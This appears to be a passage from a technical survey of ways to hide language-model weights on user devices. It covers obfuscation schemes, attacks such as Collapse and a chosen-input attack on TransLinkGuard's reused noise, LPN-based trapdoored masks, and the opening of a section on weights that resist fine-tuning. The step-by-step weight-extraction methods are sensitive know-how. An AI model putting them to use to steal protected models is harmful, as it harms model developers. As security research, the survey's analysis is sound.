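Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, examined what seven published schemes do to a weight matrix W. As with ArrowCloak, the graphics chip multiplies the input X by a disguised matrix, and the secure processor corrects the result. The schemes use four operations that allow the result to be corrected exactly and with little computation. The table applies each operation to a matrix with the columns (1, 2) and (3, 4).

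| Building block | Disguised matrix | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | WΠ | (3, 4) and (1, 2) | Put the outputs back in order |
| Scaling | WD | (2, 4) and (15, 20) | Divide each output by its secret factor |
| Sparse mask | W + S | (1, 9) and (3, 4) | Subtract XS |
| Low-rank mask | W + ABᵀ | (6, 7) and (5, 6) | Subtract (XA)Bᵀ |

Here Π is a permutation matrix, D is a diagonal matrix of secret factors, and almost all entries of S are zero. A and B have r columns each, so the mask ABᵀ has rank at most r. In the example, r is 1, and the mask adds 5 times (1, 1) to the first column and 2 times (1, 1) to the second.

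Six of the seven schemes use a single block. Soter and TSQP use scaling; Soter multiplies each layer by a secret number, and TSQP divides the weights by secret factors. NNSplitter and a scheme called Magnitude use sparse masks, which change about 0.002% and 1% of the weights respectively. TransLinkGuard uses permutations, and LoRO uses a low-rank mask. The seventh, ArrowCloak, combines a permutation, a scaling and a low-rank mask. This classification covers only what happens to the matrix. It omits, for instance, that TSQP applies its scaling to a specially trained "dissimilar" version of the model.

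*LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is designed around the need for a correction that uses few resources. Xiong and colleagues first attacked earlier schemes by comparing the disguised weights with public ones. Sparse masks, for example, produce conspicuous outliers, and a change in the variance of the weights reveals a scale factor. A dense mask, which changes every entry, would hide these statistics. But they point out that dense masks for a model with 7 billion weights could take several gigabytes, while the secure processors in user devices typically have at most 128 MB of protected memory.

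LoRO therefore builds its dense masks from low-rank factors. Inference took 1.49 times as long as without protection, while running the whole model in the secure processor took 112 times as long. Xiong and colleagues report that their attack did no better against LoRO than an attacker without the disguised weights. However, a mask of rank r can change every entry of a matrix and still affect only r of its dimensions.

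### Combining the blocks

A defender might hope to gain security by applying many of these operations in a complicated order. Zhou and colleagues prove that any such sequence simplifies to

(W + S + L)DΠ,

where L is a low-rank mask. Two permutations in a row make one permutation, and two scalings make one scaling. Scaling after a permutation is the same as scaling before it with the factors in a different order. A sparse or low-rank mask remains sparse or low-rank when the defender permutes or scales its columns, and two masks of the same kind add up to one somewhat larger mask. Dozens of operations therefore achieve no more than one of each would.

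Zhou and colleagues also prove that, under a certain condition, a combination is no easier to break than any of its parts. For example, an attack on scaling followed by a permutation would also break scaling alone. An attacker who has weights protected only by scaling, WD, can draw a permutation Π, compute WDΠ and run the attack on the result.

The condition is that an efficient procedure can turn everything an attacker sees of one block into what they would see of the combination, with exactly the same distribution and without using the secret key. This includes every version, input and output the attacker records. Adding an outer block is usually easy, as in the example. Adding an inner one can be harder, because someone who holds WΠ has to insert a scaling between W and a permutation they do not know. They can still do it if the scale factors are independent and all come from the same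 distribution, since permuting such factors does not change their joint distribution.

The condition can fail when blocks share a key. If the defender applies Π and then Π⁻¹, the two permutations cancel and expose W, even though either one alone would hide the order of the columns. The proof assumes that a suitable procedure exists but does not construct one for each pair of blocks.

Unlike ArrowCloak's argument from LWE, this reduction runs in the right direction. It turns an attack on the combination into an attack on any of its blocks, so the combination is at least as strong as its strongest block. But nobody has shown that any of the blocks is hard to break, so even the strongest may be weak.

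### How Collapse removes the masks

Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, targets the full combination. The owner of the device follows the protocol but records several versions of the disguised weights,

W_t′ = (W + S + L_t)D_tΠ_t,

in which the defender keeps S fixed and regularly changes everything else. The attacker also has the public base model and labelled examples amounting to at most 1% of the original training data.

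The attacker first has to match up the columns of different versions. Suppose the masks have rank 1, and take three columns from each of two versions. If both sets come from the same three columns of W + S, the six vectors span at most five dimensions, three from the original columns and one from each version's mask. If even one column differs, they normally span six. The attacker can therefore compute the rank to check whether the two sets match, and with larger sets can also find how many columns they share.

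The attacker starts with two random sets of columns and swaps columns until the sets match completely. For a BERT matrix with 768 columns and masks of rank 2, two random sets of 80 columns share enough columns to start this process about 94% of the time. The attacker finds which columns form a pair by removing one column from each set and computing the rank again, then adds the remaining columns to the sets one pair at a time. The number of rank computations grows with the square of the number of columns.

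Next, the attacker removes the low-rank masks by exploiting the fact that they affect different dimensions in different versions. Suppose a column of W + S is (1, 2, 3). In one version the mask changes only the first coordinate, giving (5, 2, 3). In another it changes only the second, and the defender doubles the result, giving (2, 10, 6). Neither mask affects the third coordinate, so comparing 3 with 6 reveals the factor of 2. The attacker halves the second vector to get (1, 5, 3), then combines its first coordinate with the last two coordinates of the first vector to recover (1, 2, 3).

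Real masks do not line up with the coordinates, so the attacker must first find their directions. With masks of rank 1, the same two columns taken from two versions span a four-dimensional space that contains both mask directions. Another two columns give a second such space, and the two spaces normally overlap only in the plane spanned by the mask directions. The attacker repeats this with another two versions, then uses all four to solve a small system of linear equations for each column. For BERT with masks of rank 2, each system has 768 equations and 9 unknowns.

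ArrowRevelio uses only one version, so it has to fill in the base model's values along the mask direction. Collapse recovers the fine-tuned values there because the defender keeps changing the mask. Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing the keys more often can weaken these schemes.

The attacker now has (W + S)D with the columns in an unknown order, and finishes with ArrowMatch's steps of matching, rescaling and brief training. A sparse mask changes too few entries to disturb the matching. The attacker adds only one step, right after matching, which is to fit each recovered column to a multiple of its match in the public base model. Entries with unusually large errors are probably part of S, so the attacker replaces them with the base model's values.

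In three runs on BERT, the attack aligned all the columns correctly, recovered the low-rank masks with 99.97% similarity, and found 99.22% of the entries that the sparse mask had changed. Changing S between versions as well would complicate the attack, because S would no longer cancel when the attacker compares versions. Zhou and colleagues describe getting around this by repeating the rank computations on small random sets of rows, many of which contain no altered entries, but they report no experiments with this method.

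### How well the stolen models perform

Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on BERT, the image classifier ViT-Base, and two Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. ViT-Base classified images from CIFAR-100. The other three models each judged whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and whether a film review is positive (SST-2).

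The "black-box" reference is an attacker who ignores the disguised weights and fine-tunes the public base model on the same 1% of the data. This attacker's models averaged 62.51% accuracy, while models built from completely unprotected weights averaged 91.11%.

| Scheme | Building blocks | Average accuracy after Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Sparse mask | 90.54% |
| TSQP | Scaling | 90.53% |
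| TransLinkGuard | Permutation | 90.59% |
| LoRO | Low-rank mask | 90.63% |
| ArrowCloak | Permutation, scaling, low-rank mask | 90.33% |
| All four blocks | Permutation, scaling, both masks | 89.97% |

Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the stolen model is at most five percentage points less accurate than the original. Each result comes from a single run, but in every combination of scheme, model and task, the stolen model's accuracy was less than three points below the original's. Using the disguised weights without removing the masks gave only about 40% accuracy on average, so the schemes do stop an attacker who doesn't try to undo them.

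The size of the gain over the reference is less certain. On SST-2, where guessing would be right about half the time, the reference attacker reached only 58.20% accuracy with BERT and 51.17% with the smaller Qwen model, despite having about 670 labelled reviews. Better training might raise these figures, and the disguised weights would then help an attacker less than the averages suggest. The stolen models would still be nearly as good as the originals.

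The tests also cover only the schemes' changes to the weight matrices, not the complete systems. In Zhou and colleagues' BERT example, the low-rank masks have rank 2. The method for finding the mask directions needs 6r independent directions for masks of rank r, so it could in principle handle ranks up to 128 for a matrix with 768 rows.

### Mixing columns and rows

All four blocks leave much of each column's direction intact. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a block that mixes columns in pairs. If the original columns are w₁ and w₂, the graphics chip might receive w₁ + 3w₂ and 2w₁ + 7w₂. Neither has the direction of an original column. The secure processor can still separate the results with little computation. Seven times the first result minus three times the second gives the result for w₁, and the second minus twice the first gives the result for w₂. The secure processor draws the pairs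 and the coefficients at random.

A further block mixes the rows of W as well. The secure processor multiplies the input by a sparse mixing matrix M_X and sends the graphics chip XM_X and M_X⁻¹WM_W, where M_W mixes the columns. The chip's product is XWM_W, because M_X cancels, and the secure processor removes M_W as before. Together with the masks, the disguised matrix is

M_X⁻¹(W + S + L)M_W.

Running one attention block and one feed-forward block of BERT took 903 milliseconds with this scheme and 923 with ArrowCloak. Against this scheme, Collapse produced models with an average accuracy of 62.23%, which matches the reference.

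That average somewhat overstates the protection. An attacker whose stolen model is worse than the reference can discard it and use the reference model, so poor results should not offset good ones. Collapse did much worse than the reference on MNLI with BERT (35.86% compared with 45.80%), but better on all three tasks with the smaller Qwen model, including SST-2 (66.94% compared with 51.17%). Counting every result below the reference as equal to it raises the average from 1.00 to about 1.06 times the reference.

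More importantly, Collapse was not designed for this scheme, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. They made no changes to the attack, claim no formal security, and leave adapted attacks to future work.

Mixing two columns does not change the plane they span, so an adapted attack could start by trying to match planes with pairs of public columns. Mixing the rows prevents this comparison, but the graphics chip also receives the mixed inputs XM_X. If the attacker can estimate some of the original inputs, perhaps by running the public base model, each estimate gives linear equations for M_X.

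GroupCover also mixes columns, in larger groups, but it chooses the groups by the distances between columns. Zhou and colleagues note that the base model may therefore help an attacker guess the groups. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, combines random permutations with reflections that mix small groups of weight vectors. The disguised representations can pass through several layers before the secure processor is needed, which makes SLIM up to 13.8 times as fast as earlier schemes. Wang, Guan and colleagues base their security claim on evaluations.

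### Masked inputs in TransLinkGuard

TransLinkGuard hides the order of the rows of each weight matrix. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *TransLinkGuard*, argue that an attacker cannot recover the permutation because the chance of guessing it is 1/d!, where d, the number of rows, is 4,096 in some common models. ArrowMatch and Collapse instead compare the weights with a public base model, so it remains open whether TransLinkGuard could protect a model when no related model is public.

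In TransLinkGuard, the graphics chip can run most of a layer without the secure processor. If the input is xπ and the weight matrix is πᵀW, the permutation π cancels and the product is xW. The secure processor is needed partway through the feed-forward part of the layer, where the numbers a come out in their true order but must be put in another secret order, ρ, before they are multiplied by the next matrix, ρᵀW. It cannot simply return aρ, because the device's owner could compare aρ with a and work out ρ.

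The secure processor therefore adds a random mask m and returns (a + m)ρ. The graphics chip multiplies this by ρᵀW to get aW + mW. The secure processor then subtracts mW and reorders the result for the next layer. In tests by Li and colleagues, the secure processor did less than 0.1% of the model's arithmetic, and stolen models were about as accurate as models an attacker built without access to the weights.

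If the numbers are integers modulo a prime and m is uniformly random and new each time, the mask is a one-time pad and the reply reveals nothing about ρ. The difficulty is computing mW, which Li and colleagues say the developer or the secure processor can do in advance. They do not explain how a device would get enough masks for continued use.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) measured the memory and time that new masks would require. For LLaMA-3 8B, an open model from Meta, the matrix W takes 224 MB in each layer, and computing mW takes the secure processor more than 70 milliseconds. With 32 layers, that is over two seconds per token. The model would take 187 seconds to begin answering a 128-token prompt.

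A practical system would therefore take a shortcut, they argue. It would store K random vectors n₁, …, n_K together with the products n₁W, …, n_KW. For each use, it would draw new random coefficients and compute

m = α₁n₁ + … + α_Kn_K and mW = α₁(n₁W) + … + α_K(n_KW).

With K = 10, this takes 0.7 MB and 0.23 milliseconds per layer, and the answer begins after 3.61 seconds. LoRO makes a similar compromise to save memory, generating the masks for all its layers from a few stored factors.

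### Recovering the permutation from reused noise

The coefficients are new each time, but every mask is a combination of the same K vectors and so lies in the same K-dimensional subspace. Suppose d = 4 and K = 2. The owner controls the graphics chip, which supplies a, and so can send the secure processor a vector of zeros. The reply is then just a mask in permuted order. Two such replies might be

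(2, 1, 5, 5) and (1, 3, 5, 10).

In both, the third number is twice the first plus the second, and the fourth is the first plus three times the second. These two relations define the plane that contains the replies, so every later mask satisfies them too.

The owner now sends (1, 0, 0, 0) and receives (3, 3, 8, 9). By the relations, the third number should be 9 and the fourth should be 12, so the actual values are 1 and 3 too low. This happens when the secure processor adds 1 to the second number of a mask. Adding 1 to the first number would make them 2 and 1 too low, and adding it to the third or fourth would change only that number. So the permutation moves the first position to the second, and the mask underneath was (3, 2, 8, 9). Sending a 1 in each of the other positions reveals the rest of the permutation.

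Saini and colleagues use the same method at full size, replacing the two relations with a matrix that sends every mask to zero. Working modulo a prime does not prevent this, because the equations contain no errors, unlike those in LWE.

The owner does not need to know K, because the number of independent replies stops growing when it reaches K. In simulations, the attack always worked with K replies to the zero vector and never with fewer. Rejecting the zero vector would not help the defender, because the owner could send any other vector twice and subtract one reply from the other, leaving the difference of two masks.

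Once the owner knows ρ, they can put the rows of W back in order. The same method reveals the permutation for each later layer in turn, which gives an exact copy of the model. The reconstructed LLaMA-3 8B scored 82.34% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the same as the original. It generated 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected system.

The attack needs about d + K queries per layer. With K = 10, recovering a layer's permutation took the following times on a single processor thread:

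| Model | Queries | Minutes per layer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,346 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,514 | 14.3 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,682 | 25.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,258 | 100.7 |

At these rates, the 32 layers of the 8B model would take a little over three hours and the 126 layers of the 405B model about nine days. Much of the work could run in parallel.

These experiments tested attacks on simulations of a system like TransLinkGuard that stored its noise vectors, a detail the original paper does not specify. They show that speeding up the scheme by reusing stored noise is insecure, but they don't show that the scheme would fail if it never reused a mask.

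### What the attacks need, and why more noise is not enough

Collapse needs a public base model to find the order and scale of the columns. Without one, its earlier steps can still remove the low-rank masks, but the columns remain in an unknown order. The attack by Saini and colleagues needs neither a base model nor labelled data, so it also works on a model that a developer trained from scratch. But it requires the device's owner to depart from the protocol and send chosen inputs to the secure processor. A device could monitor for this and limit suspicious queries, which would slow the attack but not remove the flaw.

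Mixing a random subset of the stored vectors each time does not help either, because the masks stay in the same subspace and the owner only needs more replies to find all of it. Storing more vectors increases the attack time only in proportion to K.

The defender cannot raise K enough for the masks to cover all 14,336 dimensions. For the 8B model, 128 MB of secure memory holds at most 56 vectors per layer. Even with unlimited memory, mixing more than about 3,200 vectors and their products would take more multiplications than computing mW directly, and 3,200 vectors would cover less than a quarter of the dimensions.

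Saini and colleagues suggest that a trusted server could instead send single-use masks and their products to the device. For the 8B model, these would total about 2.4 MB per token, and the device would need a network connection. To work without the server, the secure processor would need masks that it can generate and remove with little computation but that an attacker cannot distinguish from random numbers.

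## Pseudorandom masks that the key holder can remove cheaply

If Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) is as hard as cryptographers believe, there are masks that are easy to generate and remove but look random to any efficient attacker. Two pairs of researchers developed them independently in early 2025. Braverman and Newman (2025), in *Sublinear-Overhead Secure Linear Algebra on a Dishonest Server*, wanted to let people rent computing power without revealing their data. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2025), in *Improving Algorithmic Efficiency using Cryptography*, wanted to speed up algorithms that multiply by random matrices. Both pairs used a trapdoored matrix, which the key holder can multiply by quickly but which looks uniformly random to any efficient attacker without the key.

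### The uniform mask and its cost

If the developer adds a uniformly random mask M to the weights W modulo a prime q, the graphics chip receives a matrix W′ = W + M that contains no information about W. This holds even if an attacker has unlimited computing power and the public base model.

However, the secure processor has to subtract Mx from the chip's result, W′x. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a 31-bit prime, M takes up 65 MB, about half the protected memory of a typical user device. A pseudorandom generator can replace M with a short seed, but computing Mx still takes 16,777,216 multiplications, as many as computing Wx. Yu and Zhang (2026) explain in the lecture notes *Trapdoored Matrices* that multiplying by an arbitrary matrix requires using every entry. A mask that is quick to multiply by must therefore contain much less information than a random matrix, though it can still look random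 to efficient algorithms.

A trapdoored matrix scheme is an efficient randomised procedure that outputs a pair (M, C). M is an n × n matrix over a finite field, and C, the key, is a program that computes C(x) = Mx for every vector x. C must take far fewer than n² steps, ideally not many more than n. M must also be pseudorandom, meaning that any efficient algorithm has only a negligible advantage in distinguishing it from a uniformly random matrix. Hhan and Lee (2026), in *Trapdoored Clifford Operators and Applications*, specify that the algorithm receives all the entries of M but not the key.

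The earlier coin-flip argument for pseudorandom masks shows that this is enough to hide the weights. A public base model doesn't help the attacker, because the attacker in that argument already chooses both candidate weight matrices.

### A low-rank matrix plus a sparse one

Both pairs of researchers build the mask from two ingredients that schemes for user devices also use, a low-rank matrix and a sparse one:

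M = AB + E.

A is an n × k matrix and B is a k × n matrix, both with uniformly random entries. Each entry of E is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise a random field element. The key holder computes Bx, multiplies the result by A and adds Ex, which takes about 2nk + pn² multiplications.

For a small example modulo 17, let A be the column (1, 2, 3) and B the row (4, 5, 6), and let E have a single non-zero entry, a 7 in the second row and third column. Then

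M = [[4, 5, 6], [8, 10, 2], [12, 15, 1]].

Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 17. If the weights are W = [[3, 1, 2], [0, 4, 1], [5, 2, 3]], the graphics chip holds W′ = [[7, 6, 8], [8, 14, 3], [0, 0, 4]]. Given x = (1, 2, 1), it returns (10, 5, 4). The secure processor computes Bx = 3, then A · 3 = (3, 6, 9) and Ex = (0, 7, 0), so Mx = (3, 13, 9). It subtracts Mx from the chip's result to get Wx = (7, 9, 12). The correction takes seven multiplications instead of nine.

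The LWE mask described in connection with MOSAIC has the same form, but every entry of its E is a small error, and the key holder has to leave Ex in the result. Here E has few non-zero entries, so the key holder can compute Ex with little computation and subtract it exactly.

Over the real numbers, robust principal component analysis can often split such a sum into its low-rank and sparse parts. Real matrices can be nearly low-rank or nearly sparse, so an algorithm can gradually shrink the singular values of one part and the entries of the other, and measure its progress. Modulo q, there are no singular values, and no measure of size that respects multiplication puts one non-zero element closer to zero than another. Matrices still have a rank, but it usually doesn't reveal partial progress. With thousands of errors in E, an attacker who corrected half of them would typically still have a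 matrix of full rank. Yu and Zhang accordingly note that the construction fails over the real numbers, where the LPN assumption no longer holds.

The remaining attack is to guess which entries are clean. Even if the attacker knows A, so that each column of M gives n equations in k unknowns, they must pick k equations that E has not corrupted. With k = 512 and p = 0.16, a random pick succeeds about once in 2¹²⁹ tries.

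With these values of k and p, the key holder of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs 4.2 million multiplications for ABx and 2.7 million for Ex. The total of 6.9 million is 41% of the work of computing Wx directly. The saving grows with the size of the matrix. For n = 16,384, with k = 1,024 and p = 0.083, the correction takes 21% of the direct work. For the 768 × 768 matrices of BERT, with k = 192 and p = 0.37, it takes about 87%, so the mask saves the key holder little. These figures are rough because they are based on only one attack.

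Setting k near √n and p slightly above 1/k reduces the number of operations from n² to roughly n^1.5. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir reduce it further by cutting A and B into k × k squares and making each square its own trapdoored matrix. Repeating this brings the number down to n^(1+ε) for any constant ε > 0, or to n times a power of log n if LPN resists subexponential-time attacks. However, security then depends on the smallest squares, where LPN is easiest.

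### The reduction from LPN

In decision LPN, the solver receives A and a vector c and must decide whether c has the form Ab + e or is uniformly random. Every column of M has the form Ab + e with the same A, so M is n LPN instances side by side.

The proof that M as a whole looks random uses a sequence of matrices H₀, H₁, …, H_n, where H_j has j uniformly random columns followed by n − j columns of the form Ab + e. H₀ has the distribution of M, and H_n is uniformly random. If an algorithm D distinguishes M from a random matrix with advantage ε, then on average it distinguishes neighbouring matrices in the sequence with advantage ε/n.

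The reduction can use D to solve LPN. Given A and c, it picks a random position j, fills the columns before j with random numbers, puts c in column j, and uses A to compute the later columns as Ab + e. If c is an LPN vector, the result is distributed exactly like H_{j−1}, and if c is random, exactly like H_j. Running D on the result therefore solves LPN with advantage ε/n. For n = 4,096, this advantage is 2¹² times smaller than ε, so limiting an attacker's advantage to 2⁻¹²⁸ requires assuming a limit of 2⁻¹⁴⁰ for LPN.

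This proof works because it turns an attack on the mask into an attack on the hard problem, and because the matrices it gives to the attack have the same distribution as real masks. It also makes no assumption about the weights. ArrowCloak's argument lacked both of the features that make this proof work.

### What visible inputs and outputs give away

Even a perfect mask on the weights does not protect them if the attacker can see both inputs x and true outputs Wx. The attacker collects n linearly independent inputs, where n is the length of x, as the columns of a matrix X and the matching outputs as the columns of Y. Since Y = WX, the weights are W = YX⁻¹. For example, if a 2 × 2 matrix sends (1, 0) to (3, 2) and (1, 1) to (4, 7), its first column is (3, 2) and its second is (4, 7) − (3, 2) = (1, 5). For n = 4,096, one long document may supply enough inputs, because each token provides one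 input vector.

Keeping the outputs of one layer secret doesn't solve this if the next layer's inputs are visible, since they are simple functions of those outputs. The secure processor therefore has to carry out the nonlinear steps itself and mask every input before sending it out. It draws a mask m, sends z = x + m to the graphics chip, receives W′z and computes

Wx = W′z − Mz − Wm.

The owner of the device sees W′, the masked inputs z and the products W′z. W′ and z look random, and anyone can compute W′z from them. The owner could therefore produce a convincing imitation of the whole exchange without the device, so watching the real exchange reveals nothing useful about the weights.

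A uniformly random m would be expensive, because computing Wm takes as much work as computing Wx. Braverman and Newman use LPN a second time and set

m = Lr + s,

where L is a fixed random matrix with k columns, r is a new random vector and s is a new sparse one. The key holder computes WL once in advance, after which Wm = (WL)r + Ws takes relatively little work.

These masks resemble the reused noise in a fast version of TransLinkGuard, which Saini and colleagues broke because all its masks lay in one small subspace. Here the vectors Lr also lie in a fixed subspace, but s changes each mask at random positions, which moves it out of that subspace. If LPN is hard, the masks look random even to an attacker who knows L. Merbaum and colleagues found a similar leak in an earlier proposal, *Slalom at the Carnival*, which also derives new masks from reusable structure to save work. One version can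 reveal linear information about the inputs.

Computing Ws uses only the columns of W at the positions where s is non-zero. In Braverman and Newman's setting, the key holder owns W and can look up these columns privately. A secure processor with little memory might instead store W outside in encrypted form, where the machine's owner could watch which columns it fetched. The owner would then know which positions of m were clean and could ignore the others, which would make the attack on reused noise possible again. To prevent this, the processor would have to disguise its reads.

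### The measured cost of hiding weights and inputs

With k = 512 and p = 0.16, masking the inputs of a 4,096 × 4,096 layer adds another 6.9 million multiplications. The two corrections together require 82% as many multiplications as computing the layer directly, so this simple version saves little at that size.

Braverman and Newman avoid this by having the server compute part of the correction. Since LPN stays hard when one of the two low-rank factors is public, they use masks of the form M = HLᵀ + S, where L is public, H is secret, and S is secret and sparse. The server computes Lᵀz, and the key holder only multiplies the short result by H and adds Sz. Braverman and Newman then split H in the same way several times. Because the server multiplies by the large public factors, k can be larger, which permits a sparser S.

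The timings in the table are for n × n matrices at 128-bit security, where 100% is the time the key holder would need to do the multiplication alone. A "stream" means multiplying one hidden matrix by many hidden vectors, with the preparation time spread over all the vectors. A "single product" means multiplying two hidden matrices once.

| n | Stream: key holder | Stream: key holder and server | Single product: key holder | Single product: key holder and server |
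|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 77% | 168% | 333% | 490% |
| 2,048 | 51% | 151% | 235% | 389% |
| 4,096 | 14% | 116% | 115% | 230% |
| 8,192 | 7% | 109% | 59% | 206% |
| 16,384 | 5% | 106% | 38% | 199% |

A network applies the same weights to every input, so most of its work is the stream type. At n = 4,096, the key holder saves 86% of the work, and the total rises by only 16%. ArrowCloak's correction takes well under 1% of the direct work, but it doesn't hide the weights.

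Attention scores are harder to handle because they multiply two sets of activations that both change with each input. They resemble the single products in the table, for which the method saves the key holder no computation until n is well above 4,096. A system could compute the scores on the secure processor instead, but the amount of computation grows with the length of the text.

### Turning weights into field elements

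These masks work only over a finite field, but a network's weights are floating-point numbers. The developer therefore multiplies the weights by a scale factor, rounds them to integers and represents a negative number −a as q − a. With a scale factor of 1,000, for example, the weights 0.0314 and −0.012 become 31 and q − 12. After the secure processor removes the masks, it treats results above q/2 as negative and divides out the scale factors.

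This is correct only if no true result exceeds q/2 in size, since a larger one would wrap around. Take a layer with 4,096 inputs, weights between −127 and 127, and input entries between −2,047 and 2,047. The largest possible result is 4,096 × 127 × 2,047, or about 1.065 billion. Half of the prime 2³¹ − 1 is about 1.074 billion, so 8-bit weights and 12-bit inputs just fit. The masked numbers can wrap around any number of times, because the wrapping cancels when the key holder subtracts the masks.

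Merbaum and colleagues also use a 31-bit field and choose the scale factors adaptively to prevent true results from wrapping. They convert the results back to floating point after every matrix multiplication, so the integers do not grow from layer to layer. On a standard text collection, the rounding changed the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by at most 0.04% for two Qwen models and 0.2% for Llama 4.

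Masking also makes the weights take up more memory. A masked weight is equally likely to be any element of the field, so it needs 31 bits even if the original needed 8, and it can't be compressed. At 32 bits per masked weight, a model with 8 billion parameters would grow from 8 GB to 32 GB. This could slow the model considerably, because the speed of generating text one token at a time often depends more on how fast the chip can read the weights than on how fast it can multiply.

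### Maverick hides prompts, not weights

Maverick, a system by Merbaum and colleagues, applies this kind of mask only to the inputs of a large language model. The user runs a model with public weights on someone else's server and wants to hide the prompt and the response from the server.

The user's mask is m = Ge, where G is a public matrix from an error-correcting code and e is a new sparse vector. This is the dual form of LPN, in which a sparse vector multiplied by a suitable wide matrix looks random. Anyone can compute WG in advance, and the user then removes the mask by adding up the few columns of WG that correspond to the nonzero entries of e. For n = 16,384, excluding preparation, the user's part of a multiplication took 7.27 milliseconds, compared with 135.12 milliseconds for doing the whole multiplication locally. A key bottleneck is storing matrices such as WG, which is larger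 than W.

The 7.27 milliseconds include checking that the server's answer is correct. The user encodes the answer with an error-correcting code, which spreads any error over at least a fraction δ of the encoded entries, and then checks a random combination of t encoded entries. Without the code, comparing a few entries at random would miss an error in a single entry. A wrong answer passes with probability at most (1 − δ)^t + 1/(q − 1), which is less than one in a billion for δ = 0.2, t = 100 and a 31-bit field. A secure processor that protects weights would need a similar check, or the device's owner could alter the chip's results and study how the model's final answers change.

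Publishing WG would reveal secret weights, since G is public and anyone can use linear algebra to recover W from WG. A developer could use the same input masks with the masked matrix W′ instead of W. W′G reveals nothing beyond W′, which the owner already has. The secure processor would then subtract Mx using its own key. Merbaum and colleagues do not test this combination, so their timings show how fast input masking can be but not how long hiding a model would take.

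### Other constructions, including random walks

Vaikuntanathan and Zamir also build such masks without LPN, by placing matrices of the form PGS side by side. Here G generates an error-correcting code with fast encoding, S is a random square matrix and P is a permutation matrix. Their assumption that PGS looks random comes from code-based cryptography, and it fails for some codes.

Braverman, Jain and Newman (2026), in *Optimal Marginal Mixing for Transvection-Based Trapdoored Matrices over Large Fields*, study a simpler construction, which they credit to a 2016 thesis by Katerina Sotiraki. It starts from the identity matrix. At each step, it picks two different rows at random and adds a random multiple of one to the other. The key is the list of steps, and the key holder multiplies by the matrix by replaying them on a vector. Modulo 17, adding 5 times the first entry to the second and then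 3 times the second to the third turns (1, 2, 1) into (1, 7, 1) and then (1, 7, 5). This is the same as multiplying by

[[1, 0, 0], [5, 1, 0], [15, 3, 1]].

A walk of T steps takes 2T additions and multiplications to replay. Replaying it in reverse order with subtractions multiplies by the inverse.

Making the whole matrix close to uniformly random takes on the order of n² steps, which would save no computation. Braverman and colleagues conjecture that O(n(log n)²) steps are enough to make it pseudorandom. If the hidden constant were 1, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would need about 283,000 steps, and replaying them would take 1.7% of the additions and multiplications in an ordinary matrix-vector product.

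They prove a weaker result. After a number of steps proportional to s + n log(n/ε), the joint distribution of any s entries chosen in advance is within ε of their joint distribution in a uniformly random matrix of determinant 1. This rules out attackers who look only at a small, fixed part of the matrix. The theorem also requires a field with at least (5,000n)^(6n²) elements. For n = 256, that number has about 2.4 million digits, so the result does not apply to the 31-bit fields that a network would use.

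The conjecture covers every attacker and fields of ordinary size, but no reduction from LPN or another established problem supports it. Some attacks work on short walks. Most rows of the identity matrix contain only zeros in the first third of the columns, and each stays that way until a step changes it. A test for linearly dependent rows can exploit this for walks of up to about n log n steps, or about 34,000 when n = 4,096. Braverman and colleagues prove that the test fails for walks of order n(log n)² over sufficiently large fields, but they leave open whether other tests succeed.

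Even a long walk can't serve as a mask by itself, because none of its steps changes the determinant. The determinant is therefore always 1, and an attacker can compute it. To imitate a uniformly random matrix, the construction also multiplies the first row by a random non-zero number and adds a random diagonal matrix.

Fast multiplication by the inverse would be useful for masks that multiply the weights instead of being added to them. Hhan and Lee achieve this with a proof that assumes ring-LPN, a structured variant of LPN, is hard. Their result answers a question that Vaikuntanathan and Zamir left open. However, Braverman and colleagues warn that added structure has often made attacks possible in code-based cryptography.

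Vaikuntanathan and Zamir suggest a similar walk over the real numbers, in which each step rotates two randomly chosen coordinates through a random angle. Mark Kac introduced this walk in the 1950s as a model of a gas. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir conjecture that after roughly n times a power of log n steps, the result is indistinguishable from a uniformly random rotation. Yu and Zhang report that some classes of attack provably fail, including those that use only a few columns.

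Such a rotation would avoid the conversion to a finite field, but it hides less. Suppose the graphics chip holds R₁WR₂ᵀ, receives R₂x and returns R₁Wx. Even if R₁ and R₂ are uniformly random, the chip's owner can compute the singular values of W. Reusing R₂ for many inputs also reveals their lengths and the angles between them. If the owner can estimate enough of the inputs by running the public base model, they can estimate R₂ with the Procrustes formula and R₁ by applying the same method to the outputs. They can then recover W, up to the errors in these estimates.

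### Where the key has to be

All these schemes need a place that the attacker cannot read, where the key holder can store the key, remove the masks and keep the unmasked activations. On a customer's device, this place is the secure processor, and anyone who breaks into it can subtract M and obtain the weights.

The same limit applies to the server that Brown and colleagues consider. If that server holds both W′ and the key, the mask gives no protection against an intruder who controls it. The key might even be the easiest part to steal, because a short seed can generate all of M.

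A data centre could instead keep the key on separate trusted hardware, as MOSAIC does. Someone who copied the memory of the other chips would then get only numbers that look random. But the trusted hardware would have to take part in every layer of every forward pass, so the data centre would need a fast connection between it and the other chips. A developer who publishes a model in full can't use this approach, because everyone must be able to run the weights without a key.

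## Changing published weights so that they resist fine-tuning

A developer who publishes a model in full cannot keep its function secret, but can try to make the model hard to change. Fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training or restore dangerous knowledge the developer had removed, often at a small fraction of the original training cost. Researchers have therefore looked for weights that run normally but resist further training.

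The attacker in this setting can read every weight and knows the developer's method. With a large enough budget, the attacker could also train a new model from scratch or train one to imitate the published model's outputs (distillation). No change to the weights prevents either approach, so a defence can at best stop attackers who can afford neither.

### Making the loss too steep

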